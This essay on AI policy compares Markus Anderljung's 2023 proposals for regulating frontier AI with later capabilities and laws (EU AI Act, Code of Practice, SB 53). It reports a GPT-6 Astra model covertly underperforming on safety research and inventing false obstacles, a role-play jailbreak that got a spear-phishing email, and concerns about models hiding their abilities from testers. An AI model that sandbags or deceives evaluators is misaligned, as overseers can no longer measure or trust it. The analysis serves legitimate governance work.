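# Markus Anderljung's 2023 expectations for frontier AI and its regulation, compared with what happened

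## The 2023 interview and the argument for regulating frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence and could have capabilities dangerous to public safety. Frontier AI regulation governs the companies that build these models, rather than particular uses of AI such as hiring or policing. Markus Anderljung, then head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gave one of the more detailed early accounts of what such regulation might look like.

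GovAI is a research organisation that advises governments and AI companies on how to manage advanced AI. Allan Dafoe, who taught international politics at Oxford, founded it in 2018 as part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021, according to GovAI. Before the interview, Anderljung spent much of 2022 on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, advising on the British approach to AI regulation. He described his team's work as a mix of broad analysis and suggesting small changes to governments' plans.

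On 10 July 2023, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing global problems, released a two-hour podcast in which Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Anderljung about regulating frontier models. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and the US had no law on frontier models. Anderljung thought that policy had gone better over the previous six months than he had expected, mainly because ChatGPT had convinced the public that AI mattered. He saw the new rivalry between Google and Microsoft as a negative, because it would bring in money and might speed up AI development. When Rodriguez asked for the one thing governments should do urgently, he said they should regulate the world's most capable models, starting with the generation after GPT-4.

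### The paper behind the interview

Most of what Anderljung said summarises *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper published the same month. It argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough and that governments would have to intervene. Anderljung told Rodriguez that the paper had 26 authors, but it lists 24. Several worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which the proposed rules would bind, and according to a note on the first page, no author necessarily endorses every claim. In a summary for GovAI's website, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager concede that readers will suspect a bias towards the companies' interests and call the suspicion "healthy".

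Anderljung also warned that he would add his own opinions, the most important of which concerns licences. A licence here is government permission that a company must get before it develops, trains or releases a frontier model. In the paper, licensing is one option alongside voluntary certification and an ordinary regulator that can punish companies for breaking the rules. Anderljung and colleagues reserved it for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. The GovAI summary leaves open whether a licensing regime was "warranted and feasible right now". In the interview, Anderljung called licensing his guess at the ideal. He felt "pretty confident" about the regime as a whole, but said that some of his co-authors were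 less certain.

### Which models the rules would cover

The paper defines a frontier model as one that *could* have capabilities sufficient to cause severe harm. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control by deception. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any model on the market had reached that point, but they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might.

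Narrow systems fall outside the definition even when they are dangerous. One group of researchers had set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it returned more than 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons. The paper leaves such cases to more targeted law, arguing that people who build dangerous narrow models usually intend the harm or can at least foresee it. In the interview Anderljung used a looser test, closer to one that some of his co-authors preferred, which covered models at or near the top in capability, whatever their dangers turned out to be. That test is more practical because nobody has to settle how dangerous a model is before deciding whether the rules apply to it.

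Either way, a regulator needs a way to recognise a frontier model before it exists. The paper suggests using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Anderljung gave Rodriguez a figure of at least 10^26 FLOP (a hundred trillion trillion operations). That was perhaps more than any developer had yet used to train a model, and by the paper's estimate it would cost close to $100 million or more in computing alone. Training compute is attractive as a legal test because developers plan it carefully in advance, it rises with a model's general ability, and a company that can afford so much of it can also afford to comply with regulation.

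The threshold also has a flaw, which Anderljung and colleagues recognized. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, so increasingly dangerous models would fall below a fixed threshold. A developer could also release a model just under the threshold, and somebody else could train it further. They suggested that the threshold could fall over time by a formula, much as some dollar amounts in US law rise with inflation. But they made no firm recommendation, and the number sounds more settled in the interview than in the paper.

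### From surprising capabilities to early rules

Anderljung's argument started from his expectation that a small number of very capable models would account for much of the risk from AI, and that most other products would be built on top of them. He expected that lawmakers would, without much prompting, regulate how AI was used, but he thought capabilities that nobody yet understood would go unregulated by default.

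The makers of a language model may not fully understand it because its abilities are much harder to foresee than its training score. That score measures how well the model predicts the next word or part of a word, and it improves smoothly as developers add compute. Anderljung gave arithmetic as an example of an ability that is hard to foresee. A small model asked to add two four-digit numbers seems to guess, perhaps having learned that the answer should have four or five digits. At some larger scale, the model appears to have learned a procedure for doing the sum, and its accuracy jumps sharply.

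Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors had argued that spring that such leaps are a mirage, which appears because researchers score answers as either right or wrong. A scale that gives credit for near misses would show steady improvement. Anderljung and colleagues replied that right or wrong is often what matters, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or does not, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother scale would predict the result. The reply is reasonable, but the case for regulation does not really depend on sudden leaps, because people also find new abilities in models that have not changed. Anderljung used the term "post-deployment enhancements" for tools, better prompts, or further training that make a released model more capable. In one old puzzle, for example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Language models, like many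 people, tended to answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. They did much better on such problems when told to reason step by step, and it took people some time to discover that this instruction worked.

Even when a developer knows that its model has a dangerous ability, keeping the model from using it is a separate difficulty, which the paper calls the deployment safety problem. Developers had no reliable way to make a model do only what they intended, and users kept finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's restrictions. A colleague of Anderljung's had persuaded GPT-4 to draft a spear-phishing email, a fraudulent message tailored to one victim, targeting a politician, by saying he was a cybersecurity researcher studying such attacks. This is a better example than more colourful jailbreaks because a real researcher might make the same request, and whether the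 answer does harm depends on facts about the user that the developer cannot see.

Capabilities also spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one cost very little by comparison, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Thieves might steal it, even before release. Competitors might reproduce it: a group of researchers matched AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, about two years after its announcement. Or the developer might publish it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Anderljung said "open source" in the interview, and the paper uses that term for any free release online, even one with licence conditions. Weights could also leak after a restricted release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers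 who applied for them, and within a week people had posted copies on several websites.

The three difficulties are most serious in combination. A company might release a model with safeguards, and months later someone might discover a dangerous ability that the safeguards don't cover. By then, copies of the model have spread widely and can't be recalled. Anderljung compared this with an idea at the US Agency for International Development, after COVID, for a public database of pathogens that might cause another pandemic. He thought the idea was reasonable, but that it would be wiser to check first that defences against those pathogens were possible, because the list could not be taken back once it was online. A law that applies only to particular uses of a model would come too late in a case like this. He and his co-authors concluded that regulation has to begin earlier, with testing before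 release and probably some oversight of development as well.

The argument's description of 2023 was sound and its examples were real, but two of its premises were uncertain. The first was that the most capable models would continue to need enormous resources. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that if millions of people could build such a model, governments would do better to regulate uses and prepare defences. The second was that the danger was worth acting on before anyone had observed it. In their summary, they called the probability that the next generation would have dangerous capabilities "ambiguous", but high enough to justify targeted regulation. Because the argument was precautionary, a harmless generation of models would have made it less urgent without refuting it.

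Some of the co-authors wrote about the subject again in Lawfare a few months later, after a boardroom crisis at OpenAI. They saw the crisis as further evidence against letting the companies govern themselves.

### The minefield

Anderljung compared the scheme to society crossing a minefield with frontier developers walking in front. The first task of regulation is to make those developers test each new model for dangerous capabilities, so that they find the mines before stepping on them.

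Anderljung argued that once testers learn that a certain way of training produces a model that can help make biological weapons, the law should forbid people to build that kind of model. He did not expect such bans to hold forever, because some developers would work in secret, computing would become cheaper, and better algorithms would bring the same capability within reach of more people. Society therefore has to use the time it has gained to strengthen its defences until it can live with a capability that was once too dangerous to release. One such defence, which the paper mentions only briefly, is for companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders for the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens.

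The analogy explains why Anderljung could support strict controls while expecting capabilities to spread despite them. On this view, a restriction works if it delays the spread of a capability until people have built defences against it. The analogy is weaker for the flags, which warn careful people away from mines but also show malicious people where to dig. Anderljung acknowledged a similar point elsewhere in the interview, when he said that testers would have to keep some of their findings and methods to themselves.

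### Forecasts, recommendations and conditional claims

The two-hour interview contains forecasts, recommendations and conditional claims, so it would be unfair to judge everything in it as a prediction. One forecast was about programs that chain a language model's outputs together to carry out long tasks. Anderljung said that "most likely it's going to end up working in the future". The recommendations included safety standards, reporting to regulators and licences. A recommendation that no government adopted is not a failed prediction, and the useful questions are whether anyone tried it and what happened if they did. In one conditional claim, Anderljung thought that if a law forced a company to retrain its model from scratch, the company would be fairly likely to sell the compliant version worldwide, but if the company could comply with a little extra training at the end, that version might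 stay local. Such claims can be tested only where the condition was met.

The forecasts are hard to score because almost none has a date or a probability, and most are hedged with phrases like "my guess is" or "it's tough to tell". A forecast counts as borne out if what Anderljung described had plainly happened by December 2026, and as not borne out if events had plainly gone the other way. It counts as "too vague to score" if its wording would fit either outcome, or if it has no date and has not happened yet. This is generous to him, since an undated forecast can come true at any time and can hardly ever fail. To offset that a little, remarks about what models could already do in July 2023 do not count as foresight.

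Anderljung later served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to his GovAI staff profile, *Markus Anderljung*. GovAI's *Team* page listed him as a principal researcher in November 2026. Where the code resembles what he recommended in 2023, the likeness may reflect his influence as much as his judgement of where regulation was heading.

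## What Anderljung expected frontier models to do, and what they did

### Agents

Anderljung hedged least in his forecast about agents, programs that use a language model to work through a long task without a person directing each step. The famous example in the spring of 2023 was AutoGPT, which ran on GPT-4. A user gave it a goal, and the program prompted the model to break the goal into parts, propose a next step, criticise its own proposal and act. It worked badly. In one failure that Anderljung enjoyed, the program created a subagent to solve a problem, and the subagent created another subagent to solve the same problem. Someone used AutoGPT to build ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched Google for powerful weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever built, saved a note about it, and kept looking it up again.

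Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that such systems would "most likely" end up working, once developers trained models specifically for this kind of task and made them more robust. He gave no date. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name, is a good test of whether such systems now work. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human graders compare its work with the freelancer's. Its score is the share of projects on which the graders judge its work at least as good, with no credit for partly completed projects.

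The best agent of October 2025 scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Agents do even better on software. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a "50% horizon" of about 12 hours, meaning it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long.

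So the forecast proved right, although for more than two years the freelance results would have made it look premature. Anderljung was also right about how models would improve. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on Epoch's index of model capabilities sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to "reasoning" models and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it towards the attempts that succeed, which is much the kind of specific training he had in mind.

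### Dangerous capabilities

Anderljung expected that, without intervention, developers would keep releasing models with increasingly dangerous capabilities, and that people would often discover those capabilities only after release. It is easier to confirm that capabilities became more dangerous than that people often discovered them late.

The clearest case comes from cryptography. HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each lost bit halves the work of breaking a key, so losing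 half the bits reduces that work by far more than half. The model took 60 hours to find the attack, and its usage cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack harmed no one. Anderljung and colleagues had written in a footnote that automated searches for vulnerabilities might help defenders more than attackers, provided the defenders searched first, as they did here. But a criminal gang could also afford $100,000, and it would not have published the result.

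The evidence on biology is less direct. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

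Both companies made these judgements by the time of release, which counts against the idea that people would usually discover dangerous abilities late. But Anderljung was forecasting what would happen by default, and by 2025 the leading companies were testing for the dangers that he and others had named. The wording of the two announcements also fits his point that such tests have limits. If skilled people try hard to get a model to do something and fail, that is some evidence that it can't, but a different prompt or tool might still succeed. A dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for could also turn up after release.

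### Whether capabilities arrive suddenly

Anderljung worried about late discovery largely because some abilities appear abruptly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, had made the case for such jumps by collecting tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer and his co-authors replied that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring.

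Both sides were arguing about size, but much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and the error that remains is the pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and does not change that loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes a larger difference at OpenAI, where GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but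 also a lower score, 137.

These figures support Anderljung's general point that a model's training score is a poor guide to what it can do. They don't settle whether individual abilities improve in sudden jumps, because an index averages many tests and can rise steadily either way.

Anderljung said that loss would reliably keep falling, and it did, but not at a steady pace. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This doesn't contradict the known scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data rather than to time. But a regulator who had planned around the old yearly trend would have expected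 a slower fall. According to Radar Digital, other measures of capability did not speed up to match. Researchers disagree about why.

### The open-weight gap

In 2023 Anderljung said open-weight models were "maybe two years-ish" behind the best models. He guessed that the gap might grow a little, because companies were becoming more hesitant to publish and commercial pressure would lead to more spending on the leading systems, but he said it was "tough to tell".

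By 2026 open-weight models were months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. Nobody released a better open-weight model over the next month, so the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on that date. The gap had already narrowed a year after the interview, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind.

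Other measurements give a gap of similar size, though not the same trend. Mozilla cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of tasks that models can handle, is 4.4 months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a cycle in which a leading company pulls ahead with a new method, and others then work out the method and copy it. They distinguish three eras, and in each new era open-weight models took about half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model.

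Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, gives a reason to be cautious about such trends. Dborin fitted a straight line to the lag on one popular index, and it reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin did not take this seriously and did the same for 18 benchmarks, where the average lag was nearly flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka's measure, which uses a different index from the same testing firm, still showed a gap of three months.

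None of these measurements shows the gap growing from two years, so Anderljung's forecast was not borne out. His reasoning was better than his forecast, since the leading American companies did keep their best models closed. On 1 September 2026, by Mozilla's count, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis index and open-weight models held the next four. He seems to have missed that companies slightly behind the leaders, many of them Chinese, would have their own reasons to publish their models.

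The true lag may be longer, because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Two models with equal overall scores may also differ in specific abilities, such as breaking cryptography. Even so, the short lag matters for the minefield argument. Anderljung expected the freely available models to stay perhaps one or two generations behind the frontier, but society now has more like three to six months to build its defences.

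### Theft

In 2023, Anderljung did not know of any serious theft of a model, but he expected "at least many more attempts" as models became more useful and governments took an interest. There is little public evidence on this. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets, but the files concerned the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers rather than model weights. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own. This technique, called distillation, copies much of what a model can do without stealing its weights, and Cloutier and colleagues count it among the reasons that nothing stays secret for long.

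Both cases fit what Anderljung said, but neither is an attempt to steal a model as he meant it. Companies have little reason to publicise failed break-ins, and no one can score the forecast without a count of attempts.

### Compute as a marker of the frontier

Anderljung said he would be surprised if developers could build the most capable systems without "a whole bunch of compute". Spending suggests that they could not. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That money pays for experiments and for serving customers as well as for training, so it is better evidence of how much compute the companies use overall than of how much any one model needs.

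The 10^26 FLOP threshold was a recommendation, but it rested on an expectation that frontier models would come from training runs above that size. That expectation has not held up well. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to have used more. If Nesov is right, the threshold would still cover the strongest models but miss others that were close to the frontier or, for a time, on it.

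The main reason is that algorithms have improved. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale and used it to estimate how quickly developers learn to do more with the same compute. Their estimate is about sixfold a year. If that rate held, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in July 2023 would take 10^26 / 6^*t* after *t* years:

| Date | Compute for the same capability |
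|---|---|
| July 2023 | 10^26 FLOP |
| July 2024 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| July 2025 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| July 2026 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

After three years, the compute requirement has fallen by a factor of 216. The 2023 paper put the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $100 million or more, so the same capability would now cost around half a million dollars, even if chips had not become cheaper. The true cost is probably higher. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so gains measured at the frontier may not carry over in full to a run of 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP.

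None of this would have surprised Anderljung in principle. He told Rodriguez that the compute needed for any particular model would keep declining and that this would be "a big challenge". He also distinguished between dangers that depend on a model's absolute ability and those that depend on how it compares with others. A model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous however good its competitors are. A threshold for dangers of that kind would have to fall about as fast as the figures in the table, and would soon cover a great many developers. A threshold meant to cover only the leading developers would have to change with the amount of compute they used, and in 2026 they did not reliably train above any particular amount.

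Sara Hooker, a co-author of the 2023 paper, made much of this case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in July 2024. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Small recent models were beating much larger ones from a year or two before, and tools or step-by-step reasoning could make a finished model more capable without adding to its training compute. Hooker concluded that the thresholds governments had adopted were likely to fail, and that any future ones should adjust over time and be combined with other measures of risk. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) similarly criticised planned laws for assuming that capability would come from ever larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Caputo also thought pretraining might be "hitting a wall", which looks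 doubtful after the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026.

The 2023 paper offered compute only as an "initial way" of identifying frontier models and said the definition should also take account of data and algorithms. Hooker's objection therefore applies more to the laws that adopted a compute threshold than to the paper. A better marker has been hard to find. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan replied that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's capabilities, including its ability to evade monitoring, with a measure of how much of the work of building new models is already done by AI.

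### AI as overseer, and models that deceive

Rodriguez told Anderljung that some people thought it misguided to use AI to solve the problems of AI. He called the worry sensible but did not think there was much choice. He guessed that people would eventually have to automate many of the tasks in aligning models, that is, getting them to act as their developers intend. He also thought that an overseer could be less capable than what it oversees, much as US tax officials keep some control over banks whose lawyers know the tax code better than the officials do.

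*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures, such as deception and flattery of the user, in small open-weight models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This bears out the expectation that AI would take on such work, although people had already defined the failures and could measure them. The result falls far short of showing that automation is the only way to make very capable models behave as intended, which was Anderljung's larger guess.

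Anderljung said that if a model were trying to deceive its testers, it would have a reason to hide what it could do, and the testers would be "in a very tough spot". He suggested tempting models with fake opportunities to misbehave and studying their internal workings, but he worried that models would become harder to outsmart.

OpenAI described something close to this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research, without disclosing that it was doing worse work. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as capabilities research or as safety research. The model completed about 16% of the graded items under the capabilities description and about 10% under the safety description. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

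These were research tasks, not tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. The company said an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks. But a tester who saw only the lower score would have underestimated the model, as Anderljung had warned could happen. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find its exact cause.

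## Safety standards and reporting: the proposal and the laws that followed

Anderljung's proposal starts with safety standards, detailed statements of what a developer must do to count as acting safely. A law usually sets a broad duty, such as selling safe food, and experts then work out what it means in practice. For frozen meals, Anderljung told 80,000 Hours, they might decide "how many rat droppings per meal is OK". The draft AI Act needed the same kind of detail. It required "sufficiently representative" training data, a phrase that baffled people who worked on AI, since what is sufficient depends on what the system is for.

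In the US, an industry often writes its standards first and follows them voluntarily because its customers care. Regulators or stock exchanges may later make them compulsory. Standards bodies keep revising the technical details, so the legislature does not have to change the law each time. A legislature can instead state the result it wants and let a regulator update the requirements.

Anderljung thought frontier AI needed this flexibility because tests for dangerous capabilities were immature. A rule written in 2023 could do little more than require companies to work out what might go wrong and try their best to test for it. He worried that such a vague rule would let companies run poor tests.

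### The four practices

Anderljung and his co-authors proposed four practices as a first set of standards. One was a risk assessment before release, in which the developer would examine which dangerous capabilities the model has and how reliably people can control it. They also suggested testing partly trained copies, in case a dangerous ability appeared midway through training. They counted a capability as dangerous only if it significantly increased the risk of harm compared with what people could already do without the model.

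Outside experts would also examine the model. Anderljung wanted them partly for their skills, since finding out what a model can do takes creativity, and partly because he thought the decisions were too important to leave to the developer. He said that about 50 outside testers had spent six months on GPT-4, which was "pretty good" but would be "woefully inadequate" for more capable systems. The paper adds that testers need enough time and access, because a shallow audit can give false assurance.

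The results would then determine whether and how the developer releases the model. The paper describes four cases:

- If severe harm is very unlikely, frontier regulation adds no restrictions.
- If testers find no severe risk but remain notably uncertain, the developer limits who can get the weights and watches closely for perhaps a year.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer releases the model with safeguards, such as checking customers' identities.
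- If the developer cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it keeps the model back and considers deleting it.

After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model for new abilities and for enhancements made since deployment. The paper suggests a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months. Anderljung also wanted someone to look at how people used the models, for example by reading the forums where criminals traded advice about ChatGPT. If the risk turned out to be too high, the developer could withdraw the model, provided it ran only on the developer's own servers.

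### Regulatory visibility

Safety standards don't work if the government does not know which models companies are building. Anderljung called this knowledge "regulatory visibility" and suggested that a government office invite developers to tell it in advance which models they planned to train or release.

The paper also says regulators could begin with voluntary disclosure and later make it mandatory, as US securities law does for company finances. They could audit companies themselves or send in third parties, and they could protect whistleblowers. These measures would give regulators sensitive information about the most capable models, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted them to collect only what they needed and share it with few people.

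### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has a category for the most capable models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong to it if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure Anderljung gave in the interview. The European Commission can add models trained with less compute if they have an equivalent impact, and a company can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also change the threshold, but it was still the original number in the Commission's online text of *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026.

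Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they may have to do this before training ends.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out the main duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Companies must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Until a European standard covers these duties, companies can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice. A company that follows neither must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Anderljung described a similar arrangement, in which the law sets a broad duty and the details are set elsewhere.

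### The Code of Practice

The European Commission published its Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, two years to the day after the podcast. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the working group on governance, according to the Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). His group's part of the draft covered independent assessment, incident reports, whistleblowing and notifications to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Any resemblance between those provisions and the 2023 proposal is therefore partly his work. Other groups handled risk assessment and technical safeguards, so a match there is somewhat better evidence that people outside GovAI had reached similar views, although the groups worked closely together.

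All four practices appear in the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Before release, a company must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. It must try to draw out the full range of a model's abilities, and it must run lighter tests during development. The chapter's definition of deception covers a model deliberately doing badly when it notices it is being tested, which Anderljung had feared might happen.

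Independent evaluators must normally take part too. A company can go without them if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must explain this to the AI Office. After release, it must give outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

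A company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model. Afterwards it must keep monitoring. For its most capable models, it generally sends the AI Office an updated report every six months, whereas the paper suggested a reassessment every three. It must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

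The Code is much less specific about how much risk is acceptable. Each company defines its own risk levels and explains why they are good enough. In the frozen-meal example, the manufacturer would decide how many rat droppings to permit and explain its choice to the inspector. This approach may be unavoidable while the science is young, and the AI Office can question a company's reasons, but companies keep much of the leeway that worried Anderljung in 2023.

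The Code does better on visibility. By the time a model is released, the AI Office should normally have a report with the test results, samples of the model's outputs and the company's plans for developing it over the next six months. The Code does less for whistleblowers. The first draft had a separate measure on protecting them, while the final chapter lists non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. In a statement published with the Code, its chairs and vice-chairs called whistleblower protection a gap in the law and asked for a dedicated reporting channel. The AI Office opened one that November.

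They also warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, nor are Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese companies behind some of the leading open-weight models. The Act's duties still apply to any of their models that it covers, but these companies have not promised to meet those duties by following the Code. In a notice about its enforcement powers, which began in August 2026, the Commission said most of the relevant companies had signed and that the AI Office had been discussing their practices with them.

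### The federal reporting rule

The US government adopted one part of the proposal and later dropped it. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the same 10^26 FLOP threshold that Anderljung had given Rodriguez three months earlier. Companies developing models above it had to tell the Commerce Department about their current and planned training, their security for model weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

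The order mainly gave the government information through company reports. It did not set a standard that models had to meet or require companies to hold back dangerous ones. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Congress has not passed a replacement.

### California and New York

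California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it uses existing standards and outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

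SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California neither requires companies to undergo audits nor sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. According to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments also narrowed its protection for whistleblowers. The final text protects employees whose job is to address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger by chance may not qualify.

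SB 53 also does not require a report on a new model that advances the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, although the company could publish one anyway. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had advanced the frontier with less compute than that. The EU's lower threshold is more likely to cover such models, but it also covers many that are far from the frontier.

In September 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called its narrower scope a mistake. Nine days later, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026). He asked for recommendations on compulsory independent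 checks, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The state announced its next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), but these plans for further rules did not yet bind anyone.

California is also trying to build up the auditing profession, as the 2023 paper urged governments to do. According to Moses, one new law creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and another will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

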